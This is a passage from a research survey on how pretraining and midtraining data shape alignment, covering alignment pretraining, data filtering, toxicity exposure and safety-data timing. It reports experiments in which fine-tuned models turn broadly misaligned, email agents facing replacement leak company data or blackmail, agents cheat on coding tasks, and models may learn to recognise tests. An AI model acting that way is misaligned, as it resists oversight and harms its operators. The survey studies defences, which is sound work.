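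To test for rebound, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python code. With every pretraining mixture, the rate of misaligned choices stayed about where post-training had left it. At least for this kind of further training, the result counts against elasticity, the theory that a large pretraining dataset pulls a model back toward its pretrained behavior.

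The model trained on bad examples throughout is the informative case in this test. Post-training had roughly halved its rate, which left room for a rebound, but the improvement held. The model trained on good examples had nearly the same rate before and after post-training, so a return to its base behavior would not have been visible.

Harmful fine-tuning, by contrast, made all four main models broadly misaligned, and no kind of pretraining text consistently protected them. The team trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of dangerous sports, using a dataset known to cause emergent misalignment. One model that had earlier been trained on good examples proposed absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. According to the persona account, thousands of examples of bad advice are enough evidence to outweigh almost any starting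 belief about the assistant.

In an artificial setting, pretraining did affect this kind of spread. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes small models that learned invented tasks, each with an aligned and a misaligned variant. Pretraining mixed the two variants in different proportions, alignment training used only the aligned one, and a last stage trained the misaligned variant back in on a narrow set of cases. For easy tasks, the pretraining mixture hardly affected how far misalignment spread beyond those cases. For hard tasks, misalignment spread further when pretraining had included more of the misaligned variant, with the spread rising from about 0.20 to 0.37 relative to the change on the trained cases. The proposed explanation is that a model can spread a difficult behavior only if it has already learned the parts of that behavior in pretraining. If so,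 Tice's models may all have learned enough about giving bad advice that their differences in exposure didn't matter.

The effects on personality were less durable. Tice and colleagues also gave the models a questionnaire about traits such as Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The good examples lowered the base model's scores on both, but post-training removed most of the differences between the models.

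### What the two-choice questions measure

The main figures all come from tests in which a model picks one of two letters, and Tice and colleagues describe the results as propensities, not actions. A model can identify the answer a well-behaved AI would give without behaving that way itself.

The training documents also described scenarios like those in the main questions, and even the held-out questions covered the same kinds of risk. The team asked every question in both orders, so a model that always picks the same position scores exactly 50 percent. The ordinary model had the strongest bias toward one position, which may have slightly inflated its rate.

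The questions do measure misalignment, since the models chose the misaligned option much more often after the bad-advice training, which made them visibly misaligned in conversation. But OLMo 2 7B, which had no such documents in its training, chose the misaligned option only 7.7 percent of the time on the main questions and 3.7 percent on the held-out ones. Both figures are lower than those of the best model in the first table. OLMo 2 differs from Tice's models in almost every way, so the comparison does not show that the documents were useless, only that a developer can reach the same score without them.

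### OpenAI's test with a reasoning model

The larger gap in the experiment was that Tice and colleagues left out reinforcement learning, which takes up a growing share of post-training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak, Raymond and colleagues, March 2026) filled that gap, using a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025.

The team made three versions of a pretrained model. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice's documents about well-behaved AIs, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number about misbehaving AIs. The third skipped this stage. The team left out safety training so that it would not mask the effect of the documents, but all three models went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and question answering. After this training, the three models were equally capable.

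On Tice's own questions, the model trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in Tice's experiment, and smaller still on the held-out questions. All three models chose the aligned option far more often than Tice's models did, which left less room for a difference.

On tests less similar to the documents, the models no longer ranked in the same order. The team ran seven conversational tests, including ones for deception, blackmail and compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models. The model trained on good examples and the model trained on bad examples scored about the same on five of them. The model with good examples did better on the blackmail test, and the model with bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model with no documents on every test.

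In the last group of tests, the models acted as agents that could secretly break rules or cheat on programming tasks that had no honest solution. The three models' average scores on these tests did not differ significantly. The model with good examples did best on two of the tests and worst on another.

| | Tice and colleagues, documents after midtraining | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar in size to o4-mini |
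| Synthetic text | 500 million tokens, mixed with as much ordinary text | 340 million tokens, unmixed |
| Later training | SFT and DPO, with some safety examples | SFT and reinforcement learning, no safety training |
| Same two-choice questions | Large differences | Small differences in the same order |
| Conversations and agent tasks | Not tested | No consistent difference |

OpenAI attributes part of the result to reinforcement learning, which changed the scores in conversation more than the documents did. But reinforcement learning cannot have erased what the documents taught, because the differences on Tice's questions remained at the end. More likely, what the documents taught did not generalize far beyond situations like those they described. Tice's experiment could not have shown this because it included only such situations.

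The two studies differ in model size, later training and tests, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed to the weaker effect. OpenAI's experiment also included no safety training, so it tests only whether the effect of the bad examples lasts through training on something else, not how hard that effect would have been to correct.

In both studies, text about misbehaving AIs sometimes left the finished model better behaved than no such text. OpenAI suggests that documents on alignment, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly, make the concept more salient, so the model learns good behavior more efficiently during reinforcement learning. This would explain the scores in conversation. It fits Tice's results less well, because the late bad examples in that study did leave a worse model. OpenAI also raises the more worrying possibility that the documents make models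 better at recognizing a test.

### Later attempts

The most favorable result since then comes from training on documents that explain rather than narrate. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic discussions of a "model spec", a document that sets out how a model should behave and why, then fine-tuned them on ordinary conversations that follow the spec.

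A toy experiment shows the effect of the first stage. Two copies of a Llama model were trained on different specs and then on identical conversations expressing cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. In one spec, the reason for these preferences was affordability, and in the other it was loyalty to American products. The first copy then favored cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The fine-tuning data fit both explanations, and the earlier training on the specs determined which one each copy generalized from.

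For a realistic test, the team used a spec on self-preservation and had the models work as email agents that discover they may soon be replaced. The models could prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking company data. Documents and fine-tuning together reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning reduced the rates to 48 and 14 percent, respectively.

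This experiment also measured something close to the amount of training needed to correct a behavior. Models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach the same level of good behavior. Li and colleagues used only 41 million tokens of documents, about an eighth of OpenAI's amount, so a shortage of text probably doesn't explain why the effect of OpenAI's documents failed to carry over to agents. The advantage shrank with more fine-tuning. With the most examples, and with reasoning included, Qwen3-32B did about equally well without the documents. Li and colleagues take this as a hint that their method may add little when developers do a lot of reasoning training, although at that point the rates of bad behavior with and without the documents were too close to zero to compare.

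In May 2026, Anthropic reported something similar for Claude. Documents about Claude's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should act) and stories about admirable AIs improved behavior even on tests that looked nothing like them. Training on situations like those in the tests reduced misbehavior on those tests but did not help on separate audits. Model size is one plausible reason that stories worked here while fiction failed for Tice, since a small model may not draw a general lesson from a story about something else. According to published reading notes on *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's account of this work, the documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and models that were better aligned before reinforcement learning kept their lead through it.

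Reinforcement learning can also build good behavior directly. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, as described in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. The improvement extended to subjects outside the training data and held up under adversarial pressure. So the weak effect of the documents in OpenAI's earlier test does not mean that the company's models were hard to change.

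An essay from June 2026, *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, raises a different objection, that a very capable model might come to distrust its creators after realizing they had trained it on invented stories to shape its character. The author calls this speculative. The model would have to recognize such documents while training on them or recall them in detail afterward, and there is no evidence yet of either.

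Tice's group, Geodesic Research, ran the 2026 experiment and now says that alignment pretraining is not a complete answer to the post-training that large companies use, and that its benefits have degraded in replications. The group has moved from full pretraining runs to midtraining existing models with about 120 billion parameters. O'Brien, a co-author of the original paper, says one aim is a persona that withstands later training that accidentally favors a misaligned one. In another project, Young and others trained a model on documents that describe AIs as aligned except in a special mode, switched on by a new marker in the text, in which they can be misaligned. This is an attempt to confine misalignment from later training to that mode instead of preventing the model from learning it.

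## Removing harmful text from pretraining, or adding more of it

Removing text about a behavior from pretraining doesn't always make the behavior much easier to correct later. When Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI, the finished model improved only modestly. Other teams have removed technical subjects or toxic language, with conflicting results. A model that never learned a technical subject can be slow to learn it later, but a model that saw little toxic language can be harder to detoxify than one that saw a lot.

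### Deep Ignorance

Most research on filtering concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning usually undo the safeguards developers add in post-training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would be safer if it had never learned the dangerous material. As a proxy for that material, the study used the subject matter of WMDP-Bio, a public set of fairly harmless multiple-choice questions about biology that can be used for good or harm.

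The filter had two stages. The first checked each pretraining document against a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and stayed in the data. In the second stage, a small classifier decided which of the flagged documents to remove. Running it took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the model.

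The team used this filter in two ways. The strong version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8.42 percent of the documents in pretraining and 9.36 percent in midtraining. The weak version did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in midtraining, where it removed only 4.96 percent. Both versions discarded a lot of harmless text to avoid missing anything harmful. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier caught 98 percent of the target documents, but that fewer than half of the documents it marked for removal were targets.

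O'Brien's team then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without the filters. A model could score 46 percent on WMDP-Bio just by choosing the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a second version in which the model rated each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities did not measurably decline.

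In the main test, the team fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subject, over 10,000 steps. Resistance is desirable here, because a better safeguard means it takes more fine-tuning to teach the model the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, and the team reports that they outperformed post-training safeguards by more than a factor of ten.

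One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations when it processes dangerous material. Circuit breaking had only suppressed the model's knowledge, which quickly returned when the team fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia text. The filtered models still lacked the knowledge after fine-tuning because they had never learned it.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not much. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands, and the extra cost is small. They suspect that good training data would be harder to get than compute, since WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question how much of the durability comes from the missing knowledge,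 because filtering's advantage could disappear or even reverse in short attacks on the same models.

Filtering also works in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one sensitive class of proteins from the data made the models worse at predicting that class but not others, and that the effect was larger in bigger models.

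### When the information is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. An AI agent that can search the web could find such a text itself. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no combination worked when the team fine-tuned a model on the subject and then also supplied the abstract.

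For this reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defenses available but advises developers not to rely on it alone. The filtered models lacked the facts to answer dangerous questions, but they had not learned to refuse, and filtering had not made them less willing to answer.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is harmful. A model may learn something from that paragraph alone. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from short quotations in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for something dangerous, while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related subject.

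A classifier trained for the study labeled every token in the data as medical or not, and the medical tokens were then filtered in one of two ways. Loss masking leaves them in the text but does not train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces each one with a placeholder, so the model never receives it as input.

Token filtering reduced medical knowledge as much as document filtering did, with less damage to knowledge of biology. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. At the largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The document-filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

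Rathi and Radford also measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to catch up with the unfiltered one. They compared the filtering methods with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a finished model's activations on the target subject toward a random direction. Token removal withstood 13 times as much fine-tuning as RMU, loss masking 3 times as much, and document filtering only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien's team found a much larger, tenfold advantage for document filtering over its post-training safeguards. The two studies used different subjects, filters and tests, so the durability of filtering evidently depends heavily on such details.

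### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering depends on accurate labels, and labeling trillions of tokens accurately is expensive. Shilov and colleagues tried to make a model less sensitive to labeling mistakes. They trained it on the unwanted text instead of discarding that text, but let the text change only a small set of parameters, which they deleted at the end. Feng and colleagues had proposed that early exposure can lead a network to store a subject separately, and this method forces the network to do so.

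In their main experiment, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons. Training treated the articles in three ways:

- Articles labeled as biology changed only the reserved parts.
- For a tenth of the other articles, the reserved parts were switched off, so the model learned to manage without them.
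- The remaining articles changed the whole network as usual.

After deleting the reserved parts, the team fine-tuned the model on biology until it predicted biology articles as well as a normal model. This took 350 steps, or about 92 million tokens of biology. A model trained without the biology articles needed 325 steps, and one trained without related subjects such as medicine and chemistry needed 350. After RMU, 50 steps were enough. A normal model had learned biology from roughly 137 million tokens of Wikipedia, and relearning it took about two-thirds as much text, so very little of that knowledge can have remained in the network.

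The method has an advantage over filtering when labels are wrong. In a smaller experiment with children's stories in English and Spanish, the team tried to remove Spanish but left 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the parts of the model reserved for Spanish, it was only as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on about 1 million Spanish tokens. The labeled stories had already made those parts the best place to store Spanish, so the unlabeled stories mostly changed them too.

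The method needs about 5 or 6 percent more computing power to reach the same general ability. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports worse results from a similar technique that confined repeated passages to certain neurons. The model was worse than a normal one even before the researchers removed those neurons, and removing them did more damage to the rest of the model the longer it had trained.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters. The researchers added a small separate module for each of four specialized subjects, so that a developer could switch modules on for trusted users and off for everyone else. With a module off, the model performed much like one whose pretraining data had never included that subject. When half of the training data had no labels, the modules worked better than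 filtering. The filtered model was as good at the unwanted subjects as a normal model 85 percent of the way through training, while the model with its modules off was as good as one 60 percent of the way through. The researchers do not know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken this separation.

### Going below zero exposure

Filtering can at best remove all exposure to a subject, but other training can make a model worse at the subject than if it had never seen it. O'Brien's team tried to do this by adding documents with false information about the filtered subject during midtraining. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone and often raised test scores, possibly because even false text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

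Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict text worse. They removed the documents with the most medical content from the pretraining data, up to 20 percent of all tokens. Then they pretrained models on the rest, adding one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 normal updates. The models' predictions on general text became only slightly worse.

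The next table shows how many tokens of fine-tuning on the removed subject each model needed to match an unfiltered one. The two columns come from different tests, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Shilov and colleagues, 254 million parameters | Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 85–92 million | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | – | 0.23 million |
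| RMU after pretraining | 13 million | 0.15 million (on top of document filtering) |
| Confining knowledge, then deleting it | 92 million | – |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent | – | 2.09 million |

In the larger model, gradient ascent during pretraining made relearning take 20 times as many tokens as document filtering alone. That was still only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01 percent of the number used to pretrain the model. In the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, relearning took only 3 times as many tokens. In a longer attack, the larger model trained with gradient ascent eventually scored no worse on medical questions than the model with token filtering.

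The numbers in the second column are probably so small because the test used medical journal articles, while the models had trained on educational web pages. The unfiltered model was also unfamiliar with that style of writing, so a filtered model needed only a little training on it to catch up. In the first column, all the text came from Wikipedia, and the filtered model had to relearn the content.

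The most durable model in the second column had trained on much more medical text than the filtered models. Some exposure can therefore protect better than none, even for knowledge. The direction of training on that text matters as well as the quantity.

### What toxicity filters remove

Developers have filtered insults, threats and obscenities out of their data for years. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested the effects by pretraining 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered text. They identified toxic documents with Perspective, an automated service that scores text for profanity, insults and threats. Removing documents with high scores made the models' writing less toxic but made the models worse at other tasks.

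In Longpre and colleagues' data, more toxic documents were higher quality on average, and books were among the best sources and also the most toxic. Filtering out low-quality text made models more capable but also more toxic.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the finding that models trained on less toxic text were also worse at recognizing toxicity. Li's team reasoned that if DPO only suppresses toxicity instead of removing its source, post-training might at least suppress it more effectively in a model that represents toxicity clearly.

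### Entanglement

A network often represents a concept as a direction in its activations. A language model has far more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and some concepts have to share space. Researchers call this superposition. Li's team measures how much a concept suffers from it with a quantity they call entanglement:

*E*ᵢ = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

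Each *v* is the direction of one concept, scaled to length 1. The product is 0 if two directions are at right angles, and its absolute value is 1 if they are the same or opposite. If toxicity and medical vocabulary have a product of 0.8, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also pushes them 0.8 units away from medical vocabulary, and the model may start to avoid ordinary words for parts of the body. With a product of 0.1, the same push would hardly affect its medical vocabulary.

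The team used a toy model to find out how entanglement depends on exposure. They trained a small transformer, with only four activation dimensions, on sequences from three artificial sources. Each source produced four different sequences, for a total of 12 concepts. (With 12 directions in four dimensions, the highest entanglement can't be lower than 0.43.) The team varied one source's share of the data and trained ten models on each mixture. When that source was rare, its sequences were more entangled than the others. As the source became more common, the entanglement of its sequences fell sharply, toward the other sequences' average of about 0.8.

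By analogy, if a model has trained on very little toxic text, its direction for toxicity may largely overlap with the directions for more common concepts. Suppressing toxicity strongly enough to work would then also do a lot of damage to those concepts.

### Adding 4chan

To test this in a language model, Li and colleagues pretrained versions of Olmo-1B on C4 web pages and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its lack of rules. They kept the amount of C4 text the same and added enough 4chan text to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent of the data. The mixtures ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained two models on each.

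More 4chan text made the models steadily better at identifying toxic statements. The team also trained linear classifiers to detect toxicity from each attention head's activations. On average, these were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25 percent 4chan text than in the model with none. But the model with 25 percent had more heads whose classifiers were especially accurate, which are the heads that matter for the next step.

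That step was activation steering. The team picked the 30 attention heads whose activations best distinguished toxic text, and shifted those activations away from toxicity while the model wrote, without changing its parameters. They tried three strengths of steering and also tried instructing the model to be respectful. Perspective rated the output on a scale from 0 to 100.

Without any intervention, toxicity rose with the share of 4chan text, up to a share of 20 percent. With steering, it fell until the share reached 10 percent and then rose again, though it stayed below the level of the model with no 4chan text. Toxicity was lowest at 10 percent for all three steering strengths.

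The next table compares models whose pretraining data contained 0 or 10 percent 4chan text on two sets of prompts, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts (RTP). The last two columns show loss on ordinary web text, which rises if an intervention damages the model's general ability.

| Intervention | Toxigen, 0% | Toxigen, 10% | RTP, 0% | RTP, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
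| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

After every intervention, the model trained with 4chan text was less toxic than the model trained without it, although it had started out more toxic. But strong steering, which produced the lowest scores, raised the loss of the 10 percent model by 0.61, so the model gave a typical token only about half as much probability as before. It is fairer to compare medium steering of that model with strong steering of the clean one, because both end with a loss of almost 2.9. The model with 4chan text is then much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8)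 but slightly more toxic on RTP (14.3 against 13.3). Entanglement would not lead us to expect the extra damage either, since a clearer direction for toxicity should make steering less harmful to everything else.

### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO

The team mainly used steering and prompting, which are not safety training. It also tested SFT and DPO, which are closer to what developers do, at five levels of exposure.

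| Share of 4chan text | SFT, Toxigen | SFT, RTP | DPO, Toxigen | DPO, RTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

As the share of toxic text in pretraining increased, toxicity again fell and then rose, with the lowest values at 10 or 15 percent. The differences for SFT are small enough that they could be due to chance, since there were only two models for each mixture, but the differences for DPO are large. On RTP, DPO lowered the clean model's score by only 1.5 points and the 10 percent model's by 33, with about the same loss on ordinary text.

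This is some of the most direct evidence against the idea that exposure causes resistance. The model with more exposure started out more toxic, went through the same training and ended up less toxic. Its higher starting point can't explain that. If DPO had only reweighted each model's answers by the same rewards, as in the formula for the best penalized policy, the more toxic model should have stayed more toxic.

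The training data were general conversations and preferences, not examples chosen to reduce toxicity, which suggests another explanation for the result. 4chan posts have a distinctive style, quite unlike the replies that people prefer from an assistant. DPO may have reduced toxicity by pushing the model away from that style. What toxicity the clean model had came from ordinary-looking web pages, so it had no distinctive style for DPO to remove. Testing this explanation would require adding the same amount of polite forum text to another model's training data. This control would also show how much of the effect comes from the extra text, since the models with 4chan data trained on more tokens in total.

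The team also ran an automated attack that searches for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80 percent of the time against both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46 percent of the time against the clean model and 38.5 percent against the 10 percent model. On 200 prompts, the gap is 15 successful attacks, which could easily be chance.

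### Knowledge and tendencies

Both sets of results can be true because they concern different behaviors. Answering a technical question takes specific facts, and a model that never learned them can't supply them even if it doesn't refuse. Insulting someone takes only common words and a simple idea, so a model can still do it when the worst examples are left out of training. Leaving them out may only make the model worse at telling an insult from a joke. O'Brien and colleagues propose this distinction. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests.

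Some of the evidence for this comes from their own models, which lacked the facts but used them readily when the prompt supplied them. They also tested models from Maini and colleagues' work on safer pretraining, which had filtered out toxic and harmful text in general. These models were not consistently more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than unfiltered ones, and after safety training they were sometimes easier to attack. Tice's model with extra text about misaligned AIs ended up better behaved than the ordinary one, which fits the same pattern, though it concerns a different kind of behavior.

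Rathi and Radford tested whether removing knowledge also makes a model harder to control. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer all others. The model with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. At least in this case, removing knowledge made safety training more effective, the opposite of what Li's team found for toxicity.

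Their explanation is that a model can recognize a subject by its unfamiliarity. Medical terms hardly ever appeared in the filtered training data, so a question full of them stands out, and the model only has to learn to refuse questions containing such words. Toxic text is harder to recognize this way because it consists mostly of words that also appear in harmless sentences. To check this, they used simple classifiers on the models' activations to separate medical from other text, and then neurology from infectious disease. With the filtered models, the classifiers did almost as well as with the unfiltered one on the first task but did poorly on the second.

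Document filtering did not have the same benefit, because the resulting model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. The remaining documents presumably contained enough scattered medical terms to make them familiar to the model, but not enough for it to learn what they had in common. If so, partial exposure could be worse for control than either full exposure or none, and a careless filter might produce it.

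Reducing exposure to toxic text can also make a model less toxic. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) finds the tokens in the training data that contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their effect during training. It made models up to 10 times less toxic than ordinary training did, and up to 3 times less toxic than methods such as DPO. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rewriting toxic passages before training also reduces toxicity substantially, though it makes the model's writing slightly worse and sometimes blander. Both approaches lower the toxicity a model starts with, so adding toxic text is not the only way to make a model less toxic. These results do not contradict Li's team, because they do not show how easily later training could reduce the remaining toxicity.

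The two lines of research also measure different things. The filtering experiments measure how quickly further training can teach a model something unwanted, while Li and colleagues measured how toxic a model was right after an intervention. They did not train their models any further, so nobody knows how well the improvement would last. In the simple network behind Feng and colleagues' theory, a behavior that was once strong returns much faster than a new one can be learned. If Olmo-1B behaves the same way, the model with 10 percent 4chan text would be less toxic at release but would become toxic again faster if someone fine-tuned it on harmful data.

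## When in training to spend alignment effort

Safe behavior has to last through later training. Several teams have tested whether it does by adding safety material at different stages of training and then training the finished models on harmless data. Models trained on safety material before post-training usually kept their safe behavior better. But post-training is far cheaper, and developers can repeat it whenever they discover a new problem.

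### Labeling and rewriting pretraining text

In an early test, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of pretraining on text that an automatic scorer had rated for how well it matched human preferences. Conditional training worked best overall. It keeps all the text but labels each passage as good or bad, so the model learns what kind of text follows each label, and the user later supplies the good label. Models trained this way mostly matched ordinarily pretrained models in ability and produced text closer to human preferences. But filtering out low-scoring text worked better for programming, and training the model to make such text less probable protected better against attempts to provoke toxic replies. The models had only about 100 million parameters.

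Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, applied similar ideas to models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web documents for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and changed the harmful ones in several ways:

- A Llama model rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 to add context and explain the risks. A page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
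- Documents with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone politely refuses a harmful request, and then articles that draw a moral lesson from the refusal.
- In another version of the data, the team scattered a warning marker through harmful passages, at about 5 percent of positions.

A method called SafeBeam uses the marker to guide the model as it writes. It generates several continuations in parallel and, at each step, discards the half most likely to produce the marker next.

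All the models then went through the same instruction tuning, which included refusals of harmful requests. Afterward they complied with very few of the harmful requests in four standard tests. The team then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and repeated the tests. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complied with. From the third row on, each row adds one kind of material to the row above.

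| Pretraining data | Attack success after the mathematics |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Warning markers added | 8.4% |

The model trained only on the safest documents did worst. The 5-point difference could be due to chance, but it agrees with other evidence that removing harmful text doesn't remove harmful tendencies. The safest model, shown in the last row, was trained on harmful text with warnings attached. Evidently, what a model learns about a harmful passage from the surrounding text matters more than whether the passage is included.

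Before any post-training, the ordinary base model completed 44 percent of a separate set of harmful prompts, and the safety-pretrained model completed 11 percent. Instruction tuning hid most of this difference, but a little further training on mathematics brought it back. The ordinary model returned almost to its original rate, although the prompts before and after were not the same. The rebound is consistent with instruction tuning having only suppressed the behavior.

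Maini and colleagues conclude that developers need to build safety in from the start, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The safety-pretrained models also trained on far more safety material, including about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text. Their test of the markers has the same problem. When they introduced the markers only during instruction tuning, attacks succeeded about 30 percent of the time after training on mathematics, compared with 8 percent when the markers were introduced in pretraining, but the model with the later markers had also trained on far fewer of them.

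### When to begin

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when the safety interventions began in a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. Every model started with safe documents only, and they added the rewritten, refusing and marked documents immediately, after 20 percent of the tokens, after 60 percent, or never. Once added, these documents stayed in the mixture until the end.

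| Safety documents start after | Tokens remaining at that point | Average capability score | Where this start was safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 billion | 37.2% | With SafeBeam |
| 20% | 480 billion | 36.7% | With ordinary decoding, before and after the mathematics |
| 60% | 240 billion | 35.6% | With ordinary decoding, before the mathematics |
| Never | 0 | 36.1% | Nowhere (least safe base model) |

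With ordinary decoding, which here means choosing each token at random from the ten most probable, the models that started partway through were the safest, both as base models and after instruction tuning. With SafeBeam, starting immediately was best, presumably because the method depends on a reliable link between the marker and harmful text, and an immediate start gave the model the most time to learn that link. Simple classifiers also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly when they used the activations of the model that started immediately.

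The paper is inconsistent about which starting point best protects a model from later fine-tuning under ordinary decoding. The abstract gives 20 to 60 percent, a figure caption gives 0 or 20 percent, and the results section gives roughly 20 percent. Sam and colleagues plot the attack rates but don't list them. Only 20 percent fits all three statements, so it is the best reading, but its advantage over 0 or 60 percent can't be large or clear.

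Starting earlier also exposes a model to more safety documents in total. Quantity alone can't explain the results, because the model with the most such documents was not the safest under ordinary decoding. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may first need a general grasp of language so that safety training can build on stable concepts. Their error ranges cover repeated sampling from the same models, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if pretraining were repeated.

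Capability barely declined, and the model that started immediately had the highest average score. The models that started early were slightly more willing to answer harmless requests under ordinary decoding, but refused them slightly more often with SafeBeam.

### The last tokens before post-training

In every version that Sam's team tried, the safety documents were still in the data when pretraining ended. Keeping them there until the end may be essential. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text. Two copies got web text, and the others got mathematics, educational text, discussions of how AI should behave, or safety text. The safety text consisted of harmful requests, unsafe draft replies and critiques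 of those drafts.

All six copies then went through the same SFT, which taught them to refuse harmful requests. The copy trained on safety text refused 88.2 percent of them, and a copy trained on web text refused 89.5 percent. The next stage was further post-training unrelated to refusals, either DPO for general helpfulness or reinforcement learning on arithmetic. The table shows how many percentage points each copy's refusal rate fell, averaged over three random seeds. The last row is from repeating the experiment with Pythia, a different model.

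| Further training | Lost after web text | Lost after safety text |
|---|---|---|
| DPO for helpfulness | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, reaching a target number | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| DPO for helpfulness, Pythia | 25.3 | 10.5 |

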